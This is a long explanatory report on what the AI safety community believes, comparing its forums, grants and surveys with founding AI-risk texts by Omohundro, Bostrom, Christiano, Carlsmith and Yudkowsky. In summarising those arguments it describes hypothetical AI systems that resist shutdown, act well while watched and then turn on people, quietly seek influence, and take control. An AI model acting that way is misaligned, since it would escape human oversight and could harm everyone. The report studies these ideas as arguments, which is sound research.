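# What the AI Safety Community Believes: Surveys, Grants and Forum Texts Compared with Its Founding Arguments

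## The community, its forums and the ways its views are measured

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that this broad definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk, because many of them have in mind catastrophes from future systems. For example, someone who studies why a bank's software unfairly turns down loan applicants is working to reduce harm from AI, but would probably call the subject AI ethics and may well see AI safety people as a rival camp.

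In the narrower usage, the AI safety community is everyone who works on, funds or regularly discusses preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The core figures are those who lead organisations, control grant money or write what everybody else reads. The ordinary participants are the other researchers, forum users, students and donors. Outsiders tend to get their idea of what the community believes from a few founding texts, above all Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Whether community members believe what those texts argue is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

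### Some vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of what humanity could otherwise have become. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would count, even if nobody died when it took power.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI that can do most of the work humans do. Different surveys define it differently, so two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may be expecting different things.

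Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system aims at and what the people who build or use it want. Alignment researchers try to prevent this mismatch, and the outcome they fear most is a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against human wishes. In an AI-enabled human takeover, by contrast, the AI does exactly what its owners tell it to, and the owners use it to seize lasting power.

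Longtermism is the moral view that effects on the very distant future matter most, or are among the things that matter most. It includes no prediction about AI, and people can fear AI without being longtermists. Someone who expects an AI takeover within ten years has plenty of reason to worry even if they care only about people now alive.

"P(doom)" is the community's half-joking shorthand for the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe on this scale. It has no standard definition, so one person who says 20% may mean extinction this century, while another may mean any permanent loss of human control, at any time.

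### From a mailing list to a field

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the far future of humanity, to February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded that July. Yudkowsky started both, but the discussions on the list exasperated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he thought the other participants could not reason properly, turned to safety research himself, made less progress than he wanted, and then decided to teach people the reasoning skills he believed the research required.

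This explains why much of AI safety grew up on a website about clear thinking. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and seeded it with his roughly 700 existing posts, known as the Sequences. LessWrong still recommends them in its guide for new users, and acknowledges in a footnote that getting people to think better about AI was one of his "ulterior motives" for founding the site.

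LessWrong nearly died in the mid-2010s, as Yudkowsky and other prominent writers moved to other projects. A team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it in 2017 with new software and its first full-time developers. According to the EA Forum's wiki article *LessWrong*, by July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the site and the organisation that runs it over $2.3 million, while the Future Fund had given $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund also funded AI safety work directly, so they supported both the research and the forum where people argued about it.

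Meanwhile a few academics took the subject into universities. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues were unimpressed. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off this kind of work as "very fringe". (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and its main funder is one of the biggest in AI safety, as the article discloses.)

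Much of the AI safety community's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. EA began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and later made AI one of its top priorities. Its largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Donors with EA ties support many safety research non-profits and training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

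AI companies were hiring at the same time. DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered alignment researchers more computing power and prestige than a university could, and Transformer reports that companies and non-profits now do more and more of the work. Computer science departments have also become more receptive to the field. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism (EA), writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety has become a separate field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups are displacing EA groups on many campuses. A survey of effective altruists would have reached a good part of the AI safety community ten years ago, but today it would miss many people who came in through a company or a machine-learning degree and never had anything to do with EA.

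In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They base this on online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. The case is plausible for people who take part in those activities. It is weaker for a company engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour but has never opened LessWrong, because a study of forums and prize competitions would probably miss such a person.

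### The forums and who may post on them

Three websites host most of the community's public discussion, and all three run on closely related software.

LessWrong is open to anyone, but moderators read each new user's first post or comment before it appears, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard than other newcomers. LessWrong tells these writers that they may question positions common on the site, but that moderators may reject a post that ignores the existing arguments. Rejected posts go on a public page without the author's name, so readers can check the moderators' decisions.

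The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is for technical and strategic work on alignment and is far more exclusive than LessWrong. AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of questions and answers for newcomers, put the number of people who could post without review at about 50 to 100 as of 2021. Existing members have to be excited about a person's work before that person can join, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. One of the forum's administrators, in a comment on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, said that the team does not reply to applications and only consults them when it next sends out invitations. Everyone else can submit a piece for review, or post it on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so a researcher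 who counts posts on both sites could count the same post twice.

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, which covers all of effective altruism's causes, including AI. Anyone may post, and moderators check only a new user's first contribution, mainly to keep out spam.

On all of these sites readers vote posts and comments up or down. A post's karma is its running vote total, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. Posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page for longer, and users with more karma have stronger votes. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma, according to a table that jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, helped to write. Users can also cast a "strong" vote by holding the button down. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a new user, 3 from a user with 100 karma, 6 with 1,000, 9 with 10,000,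 and a maximum of 16 with 500,000. EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same figures.

Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked EA Forum users whether giving stronger votes to people with more karma was a good idea. He worried about circular feedback, in which people with the dominant views collect karma, gain stronger votes and use them to reward posts they agree with. A commenter called Jason gave an example of how a single post could fare. Nine readers each give it an ordinary upvote worth 2 points, which adds 18. Three veterans strongly downvote it, at 9, 8 and 7 points, which takes away 24. The post ends up at −6 and drops out of sight, although three quarters of the voters liked it.

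Defenders of the system replied that karma is a fair if imperfect guide to who has good judgement about posts, and that well-argued posts for unpopular views still do well. Both sides relied mostly on their own experience. One commenter suggested testing whether the most upvoted posts match the views of the users with the most karma.

Even if the critics are wrong about groupthink, karma is a bad measure of what forum users believe. By design, established users' votes count for more. Both forums also ask people to upvote what they want to see more of, which can easily include a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Comments now have a separate button for agreement that doesn't affect karma.

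### Answers, decisions and publications

Researchers who want to know what the community thinks have used surveys, records of money and jobs, and the community's own writing.

A survey records how each person answered a particular wording of a question on a particular day. It is the most direct way to measure a belief, because the researcher can ask about the exact claim of interest, but a representative sample is hard to get. A survey needs a sampling frame (the list or channel its respondents come from), and a community without a membership roll has no obvious one. A link on LessWrong misses people who don't read the site, and an email to the staff of safety organisations misses students and donors. Some people who are invited won't reply, and if worried people are more likely to reply than relaxed ones, the survey will overstate the average level of worry, an error called non-response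 bias. The AI Alignment Forum team once surveyed 34 early users of the site, who rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. The results are useful for running a website, but they would be close to worthless as evidence of what alignment researchers believe, because the sample is tiny and made up of eager users, and the question was about reading habits.

A grants database shows how much a funder gave to each organisation, and a staff list shows who took a post. From many such decisions one can infer revealed priorities, meaning the priorities that show in where people put their money or labour. This evidence has an advantage over survey answers, because people give something up when they make these decisions. But people can only choose among the options they have. MacAskill notes that a technical safety researcher at some companies could start on something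 like $1 million a year, including shares, while a public campaigner earns much less and gets "a lot more hate". Several of the causes he would like people to take up have hardly any organisations that could hire them. Someone who thought campaigning was the most important work in the world might still take the company job, and a staff list would not distinguish them from someone who thought the opposite. Funders have a similar problem, since they can only support projects that somebody is willing and able to run.

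Published texts are plentiful, and studying them doesn't require anyone to agree to an interview. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) draws on 2,138 items from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints, along with books, blogs, newsletters, wiki entries and transcripts of talks. It uses some 28,000 LessWrong posts only as a baseline, so its picture of the field leans towards people who write papers or get onto the selective Alignment Forum. Such a collection is better for measuring how much writers discuss a subject than what they believe about it, because a long post about an argument may defend it or attack it.

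Much opinion is also never published. MacAskill believes that most EA-style analysis of AI takes place in person, in private chat channels or in unpublished documents. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for anything unflattering to the company. Lately there is also some doubt about whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. By mid-2026 both LessWrong and the EA Forum had rules on text produced by language models, and LessWrong allowed light editing by a model but not heavy editing.

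### A book and a job

Suppose a student reads *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could pursue goals of its own and take control. Ten years later she works full time on stopping human coups, designing rules to keep a general or a chief executive from using obedient AI to seize a country. Has she rejected the book's argument?

She might have. Perhaps she now expects AI systems to do as they are told and thinks the danger comes from whoever gives the orders.

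Or she might accept all of it and choose a different problem because fewer people work on it. If many capable people already work on misaligned takeover and almost nobody works on coups, one more person may do more good on coups, even if they are the smaller danger. MacAskill makes this sort of argument, and reports that several people who rate the risk of AI takeover much higher than he does agree, to varying degrees, that other problems deserve more work. These were private conversations with people he knows, so they are weak evidence of how common this combination of views is, but they do show that it exists.

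She may also agree with Bostrom that AI could permanently end human control, but for reasons that are not in his book, such as races between companies or how present-day models behave in tests. She might then work on coups because the same safeguards, such as checks for hidden instructions inside a model, would help against both dangers. Her job and reading list would not reveal this, so to tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask her how likely she thinks a takeover is, which steps of Bostrom's argument she accepts, and why she chose her job.

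## The founding arguments, broken into claims that can be surveyed

Before researchers can ask people which steps of Bostrom's argument they accept, someone has to write the steps down. Researchers also have to decide whether Bostrom is the right author to ask about, because several people made the early case for AI risk and they disagree with one another.

### Which texts count as founding

One way to identify the founding arguments is to follow the citations. Carlsmith's long report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), cites eight authors who had already voiced the worry, starting with Yudkowsky in 2008 and including the physicist Stephen Hawking. The list omits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, although LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* credits him as the first to explore one of the central ideas.

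Syllabuses are another source of founding arguments. AI Safety Fundamentals offers people taking its courses a recording of Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. The 2021 curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals and a 2024 MATS reading list both link to *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a sudden takeover is probably not how things will go wrong. So a newcomer may read two authors who contradict each other on a basic point, and the teacher may have assigned either one to dispute his argument.

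Community members also compile their own lists. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) includes an essay by Tom Adamczewski, although much of it discusses how the arguments have changed and where they are weak.

The choice of founding texts can reverse a finding. Suppose a survey shows that most safety researchers expect humans to lose control gradually. Someone who counts only Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's texts as founding will report that the field has dropped its original argument, while someone who also counts Christiano's will report that the field agrees with a post on its own reading lists.

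A workable list has seven texts: Omohundro's paper on AI drives (2008), Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Christiano's post (2019), Carlsmith's report (2021), Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The last is too recent to be a founding text, but it shows whether Yudkowsky still stands by his conclusion.

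### Six claims

Between them, these works make six claims that a survey could ask about one at a time:

1. People will be able to build AGI, or something well beyond it, soon.
2. Goals and intelligence are independent, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. This is instrumental convergence.
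4. It is hard to make such a system aim at what its makers want.
5. A takeover would be fast, or at least so decisive that nobody could undo it.
6. The value of the long-term future makes preventing this the top priority.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone can believe that AGI is coming soon and alignment will be easy, or that AGI is a century away and alignment is very hard.

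### From a harmless goal to a dangerous machine

In its original form, the claim that intelligence and goals are independent is modest. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, credits Bostrom's 2012 paper with formalising it, then defends a narrower version, which holds only that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals can exist. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but will not make it realise that it ought to win or help the poor instead.

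Carlsmith also notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so intelligence and decent goals might still tend to go together in practice. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, stresses that Bostrom describes an AI that somebody *could* build, whose final goals are fixed and override everything else. A respondent could therefore agree with the thesis and still expect AIs trained on human writing to turn out fairly kind.

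Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why an arbitrary goal would be dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI with harmless goals can still be harmful. A goal-seeking system does better if it understands how it works and improves itself, so it will tend to do both. It also has a reason to keep running, since it is probably better placed than anyone else to achieve its goal. A chess program that could reason like this would have a reason to resist being switched off, even without fearing death, because it can't win games while it is off.

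Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Later summaries tend to lose this qualification, and the LessWrong Wiki concludes that all advanced AIs will pursue such goals. A survey that used the wiki's wording would count some people who agree with Omohundro as disagreeing with him. Survey questions also have to explain the idea, because some AI researchers don't know the term "instrumental convergence".

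Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from how companies train AI. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because scoring well is how a system gets used and trusted. Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often training would produce such a system rather than one that simply does as intended, but he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also sees a reason for hope, which is that training changes systems a little at a time, so they might be doing roughly the right thing before they are clever enough to scheme.

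That is much weaker than the wiki's version. Academic philosophers also state the argument conditionally. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking and say that dangerous behaviour is likely "under certain assumptions".

### One try, or many

Yudkowsky thinks engineers won't be able to learn from failures with AGI as they usually do with other technology. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of a post from June 2022, he argues that everything depends on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone. Developers can't train such a system by letting it do lethal things and penalising it afterwards. They have to train it, or something like it, while it is too weak to be dangerous, and hope that the good behaviour survives a large jump in ability. Some faults may appear only after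 the jump. In particular, a system that understands its situation well enough can behave well for as long as its developers are checking.

He also doesn't think people can simply decline to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expects five other developers to reach a dangerous level within about two years of the first. A weak, safe system wouldn't help, he argues, unless it could stop them.

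Yudkowsky still doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also sets a very low bar for success, and would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would have to answer no to a survey question about whether alignment is impossible, as the optimists would.

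The "one try" argument depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) says that *Superintelligence* relies on a sharp, discontinuous jump in AI capabilities. In the book, this jump lets a single system get so far ahead that it can take over, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. It also rules out fixing alignment by trial and error, and it makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If progress were gradual, people would presumably first see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

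Yudkowsky's scenario is faster still. He describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades someone to mix the proteins that come back, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone "within the same second". *The Problem*, a post with a similar message, notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Carlsmith cites a nearly identical comparison from Bostrom but doesn't conclude that progress has to be sudden.

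In Christiano's version there may be no such moment. AI gets very good at whatever people can measure. For example, police forces lower reported crime by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people do get richer, and intellectuals argue about whether anything is wrong. Meanwhile, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and wait. The end could come suddenly, in a cascade of failures during a war or a cyberattack, or without any visible disaster, with an automated army ignoring a general's order.

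Christiano says he would expect something closer to the sudden version if AI progress were fast enough, so he and Yudkowsky disagree more about speed than about the underlying mechanism.

| Claim | Omohundro | Bostrom | Christiano | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon | Silent | Leaves the date open | Silent | Weakens: 65% by 2070 | Asserts |
| Goals and intelligence are independent | Assumes | Asserts, in principle | Assumes | Weakens: doubts it settles what happens in practice | Asserts, in principle |
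| Instrumental convergence | Asserts, as a default | Asserts | Weakens: "very plausible" | Asserts, as a default | Asserts |
| Alignment is hard | Weakens: needs careful design | Asserts | Asserts, but unsure how hard | Weakens: 40% for his version | Asserts, as close to fatal |
| Takeover is fast or decisive | Silent | Asserts both | Drops "fast", keeps "decisive" | Drops "fast"; 40% for "decisive" | Asserts both |
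| The long-term future makes it the top priority | Silent | Asserts, in a 2013 paper | Silent | Drops | Drops: everyone alive would die |

### Six plausible steps and a 5% answer

Of these authors, only Carlsmith gives a probability for every step. He divides the argument differently from the list above and covers only catastrophes by 2070. He considers AI that outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would gain from power over people. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

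| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
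| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thinks a fully safe system would be very hard to build, but his 40% for the third step concerns the less demanding goal of a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually encounter. Tests, laws and the fear of losing money might be enough to achieve that. His other 40% reflects how much worse the end of human control would be than a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expects people to fight back and correct some of their mistakes along the way.

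A low p(doom) is poor evidence that somebody rejects the founding arguments. A respondent who gives each of the six steps a 70% chance would tick "likely" for every step, but multiplying them gives 12%, so she would tick "unlikely" for the catastrophe. Her answers are consistent. To get a total above one half, she would have to give each step about 89%.

Carlsmith acknowledges that multiplying can also mislead. People may set the later probabilities too low because they fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already come true. They are also often reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%, so every extra step lowers the total. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith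 suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

When he used the lowest and highest figures he considered reasonable, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about it.

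In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the separate steps, so the probabilities in the report's table no longer multiply to his overall estimate. The later number is the better one to quote as an example of a core figure's opinion.

The totals can also hide where two people disagree. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, includes a much shorter calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord: a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 times a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe, or 10% in all. Ord's total was about double Carlsmith's original one. But if the systems Carlsmith describes were certain to arrive, his remaining steps would give only 8%, against Ord's 20%. The comparison is rough, because the two calculations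 cover different periods and Ord's includes more kinds of catastrophe. Still, it suggests that they disagreed mainly about how dangerous AGI would be, and less about whether it was coming.

Even a careful restatement can change the question that survey respondents answer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rewrites Carlsmith's steps as claims that researchers can check separately. It splits his description of powerful systems into several questions, such as whether AI will pursue goals consistently over long periods and whether it will know when it is in training, which makes the argument easier to test. But it also changes "by 2070" to "the not-too-distant future", which a respondent could take to mean ten years or a hundred.

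### How the arguments changed

Adamczewski wrote his essay while working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He found that Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, had dropped the sudden jump but kept misalignment as the source of the danger. Others had dropped misalignment too, and worried that criminals or governments would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would gradually wear away what people value. These newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, and Adamczewski thought that the dangers unrelated to misalignment were rarely existential.

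Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, concentrated on the sudden jump. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he examines what he calls the "brain in a box" scenario, in which one highly general AI appears in a world that has seen nothing much like it. If capable systems arrive gradually instead, people can see weaker ones misbehave and have time to respond. Garfinkel's objection most weakens the arguments in *Superintelligence* and "AGI Ruin". It weakens Christiano's argument less, because his story already assumes that people see the problem coming and fail to fix it.

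Carlsmith had read both critics and thought the change was smaller than they suggested. He and various people he knew had kept much the same core argument, that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their goals were bad, might by default try to disempower people. He never regarded a sudden jump as essential.

Adamczewski said it was often unclear which argument motivated people in the field, and asked them to say. Some replies to *A shift in arguments for AI risk* show why we can't find out just by reading the famous texts. One commenter, who was summarizing the essay for other researchers, was most motivated by the belief that AI would have a huge impact and that it was worth trying to make that impact good. That reason depends on at most the first of the six claims. Another had the impression that many people who worried about a sudden jump thought it less than 50% likely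 but prepared for it because it would be so bad, though this commenter didn't know the community well enough to say how many.

A third reply was that individuals might not have changed their minds. There were surely people in 2010 who thought the main danger from AI was bad people using it, but they weren't part of the community. If they joined later, the community's average opinion would have shifted without anyone being persuaded. To test this, a researcher would need to survey the same people again years later, or at least ask respondents what year they joined.

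Founding authors are still writing, and by 2026 two of the best known were giving nearly opposite advice. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, for reasons that depend on whose lives are counted.

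### Whether the case needs longtermism

Bostrom's simplest model counts only people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have an average of 40 more years. With it, medicine could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they could expect about 1,400. If launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch still raises average life expectancy as long as

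(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which works out at any risk below about 97%. He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most cases the best delay is a few years at most, unless the risk starts out very high and safety research makes slow progress. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for another paper, and says that from that perspective existential risk becomes a central concern.

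So whether someone counts future people matters a great deal for policy. Claire Zabel argued in *EA and Longtermism* (2023) that it doesn't matter for whether they worry about AI in the first place, even though she led the team at Open Philanthropy that tried to grow the longtermist part of effective altruism (EA). She wrote that neither EA nor longtermism was still a "crux" for working on existential risk, meaning a belief that would change someone's decision if it changed. If AI might soon kill you and the people you love, that is reason enough to want to stop it. She thought longtermism had mattered more when the danger seemed remote, and that rapid AI progress and the handling of Covid had since made catastrophe easier to take seriously.

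Shulman and Thornley make a similar case to governments. They use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI catastrophe and 3% for engineered pandemics over the next hundred years, and his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If that risk is spread evenly over ten decades, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on prevention. They also say that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Ord's figures are educated guesses, but the case for more spending would still hold if they were somewhat too high.

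This shows that reducing existential risk deserves more money, but not that it should be funded before everything else. The forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* repeats Zabel's argument, and one commenter, evidently Thornley, objected. By one of his and Shulman's more optimistic calculations, reducing existential risk saves the life of a person alive today for about $9,000. The same money spent on preventing malaria saves about two lives. Anyone who cares only about people now living should therefore fund malaria prevention.

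Another commenter replied that $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's dollars, might cut the risk by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average, at $325 each. The two estimates of the cost per life differ by a factor of almost 28, and the comparison with malaria depends on which is more accurate. Both depend on how much risk a given amount of money removes, and Thornley conceded that there is little evidence about this.

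Other commenters gave more cases where longtermism makes a difference. Someone who counts only present deaths should consider a disaster that kills half of humanity about half as bad as one that kills everybody, and one commenter thought such partial disasters much more likely. Another pointed out that some effective altruists think farmed and wild animals suffer so much that the near future is bad on balance. Without some hope for the distant future, those people might have no reason to prevent extinction.

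Zabel's critics were more concerned about recruitment. She had conceded that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had come in through EA, and that in 2022 she knew of relatively few people drawn in by the risk alone. Jelle Donders added that people who set out to do the most good will work on existential risk while it is the most important problem and can switch if that changes, whereas people recruited to fight one danger may never reconsider. OllieBase, who mostly agreed with Zabel, wrote partly because people have a reason not to contradict a funder in public. For the same reason, friendly comments under any grantmaker's post may understate disagreement.

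Some organisations were already changing how they described their work. Open Philanthropy renamed Zabel's team from "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "GCR Capacity Building" (GCR means global catastrophic risks). Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, saw this as part of a wider move away from longtermist language, which he mildly opposed because he feared for longtermist work that isn't about catastrophes. We can't tell from the new name whether anyone's moral views had changed. Zabel proposed the new emphasis as a better way to recruit people and didn't ask anyone to give up longtermism.

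A survey should therefore split the claim about the long-term future into two questions. The first is whether future people matter as much as present ones. Researchers have surveyed ordinary participants about longtermism directly. The second is whether respondents would still put AI first if only people alive today counted.

### Three kinds of gap

Members' views can differ from a founding text in three ways, and each takes different evidence to detect.

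The simplest gap is a difference in conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith put the risk by 2070 at 5% and later at over 10%. To find such a gap, a survey has to ask for a probability and specify exactly what it refers to. It also has to ask about each conclusion separately. Under Bostrom's model, it is best to launch superintelligence at levels of risk that would horrify most people, so someone could share Yudkowsky's fears about misalignment and still reject the ban he wants.

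In a gap in reasons, people agree on a conclusion but for different reasons. Christiano and Yudkowsky both think humans could permanently lose control, but Christiano expects it to happen through an economy full of AI systems that people have come to rely on. Shulman and Thornley, like many longtermists, want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophe, but their argument doesn't count future people. A survey that asks only about p(doom) or priorities will miss these differences. It has to ask about each step of the argument, and ideally which steps respondents would have to give up before changing their minds.

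A gap in emphasis can exist without disagreement. The student, for example, might accept all of *Superintelligence* and work on coups only because fewer people work on them. Records of jobs, grants and forum posts can show such a gap, but not the reason for it.

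## What core figures say when surveyed

Nobody keeps a list of the community's core figures (its leaders, funders and most widely read authors), so anyone surveying them must first decide who counts as one.

### Who gets the invitation

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett aimed to survey prominent researchers. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people in AI safety and AI governance, some independent and the rest at organisations such as MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five of them replied.

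*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) selected people more for what they worked on than for their prominence. In May 2021 Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, tried to reach everyone who studied long-term AI topics at six organisations, plus some people who had recently left OpenAI. At most of the organisations he relied on a contact to pass the survey on. The contact at OpenAI posted it in a chat channel with 85 members and told people to answer only if they fitted his description, so his total of about 117 recipients is partly a guess. Forty-four people replied, and none gave DeepMind as their employer.

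In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees. The summit is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

Bensinger's survey, and to a lesser degree that of Clarke and colleagues, covered researchers at the community's central organisations. A junior researcher at MIRI would have qualified for Bensinger's survey, but the head of a foundation who did no research would not. The summit comes closer to the leaders, but only if the organisers invited the right people. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) instead picked a panel of 14 alignment researchers by name for *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*.

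| | Clarke and colleagues | Bensinger | 2026 summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
| Basis for inclusion | Prominence and employer | Employer and subject | Attendance at an event |
| People invited | 135 | About 117 | Not published |
| Published replies | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Main question | If AI causes an existential catastrophe, which kind will it be? | How likely are AI problems to make the future drastically worse? | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? |

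### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that the catastrophe had taken each of these forms:

- One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. They labelled this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
- Several AIs that have learned to seek influence during training fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all control.
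- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- AI contributes to a war between humans that would not have been so disastrous without it.
- Somebody misuses AI on purpose.
- Something else happens.

The influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios are the two halves of Christiano's 2019 post.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "something else". (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) Individual respondents held much stronger views than these similar medians suggest. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and for "Superintelligence" the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. But respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to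 6 (the kind of certainty one has about a fair die).

If only Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's texts count as founding, the typical researcher attributed about 10% of the risk of an AI catastrophe to the original scenario. If Christiano's two scenarios are included, the median total rises to 50%, with the rest attributed to other causes, such as war, misuse or a scenario nobody had yet described.

There is also some evidence that individuals had changed their minds. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they now gave the "Superintelligence" scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. This suggests that the community's average had not shifted only because new people joined, a possibility raised in one reply to Adamczewski's essay. But the result relies on people remembering what they used to think. It also doesn't show that they had come to find a sudden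 takeover implausible. The scenarios' probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a person who became more worried about war had to lower the probability of something else.

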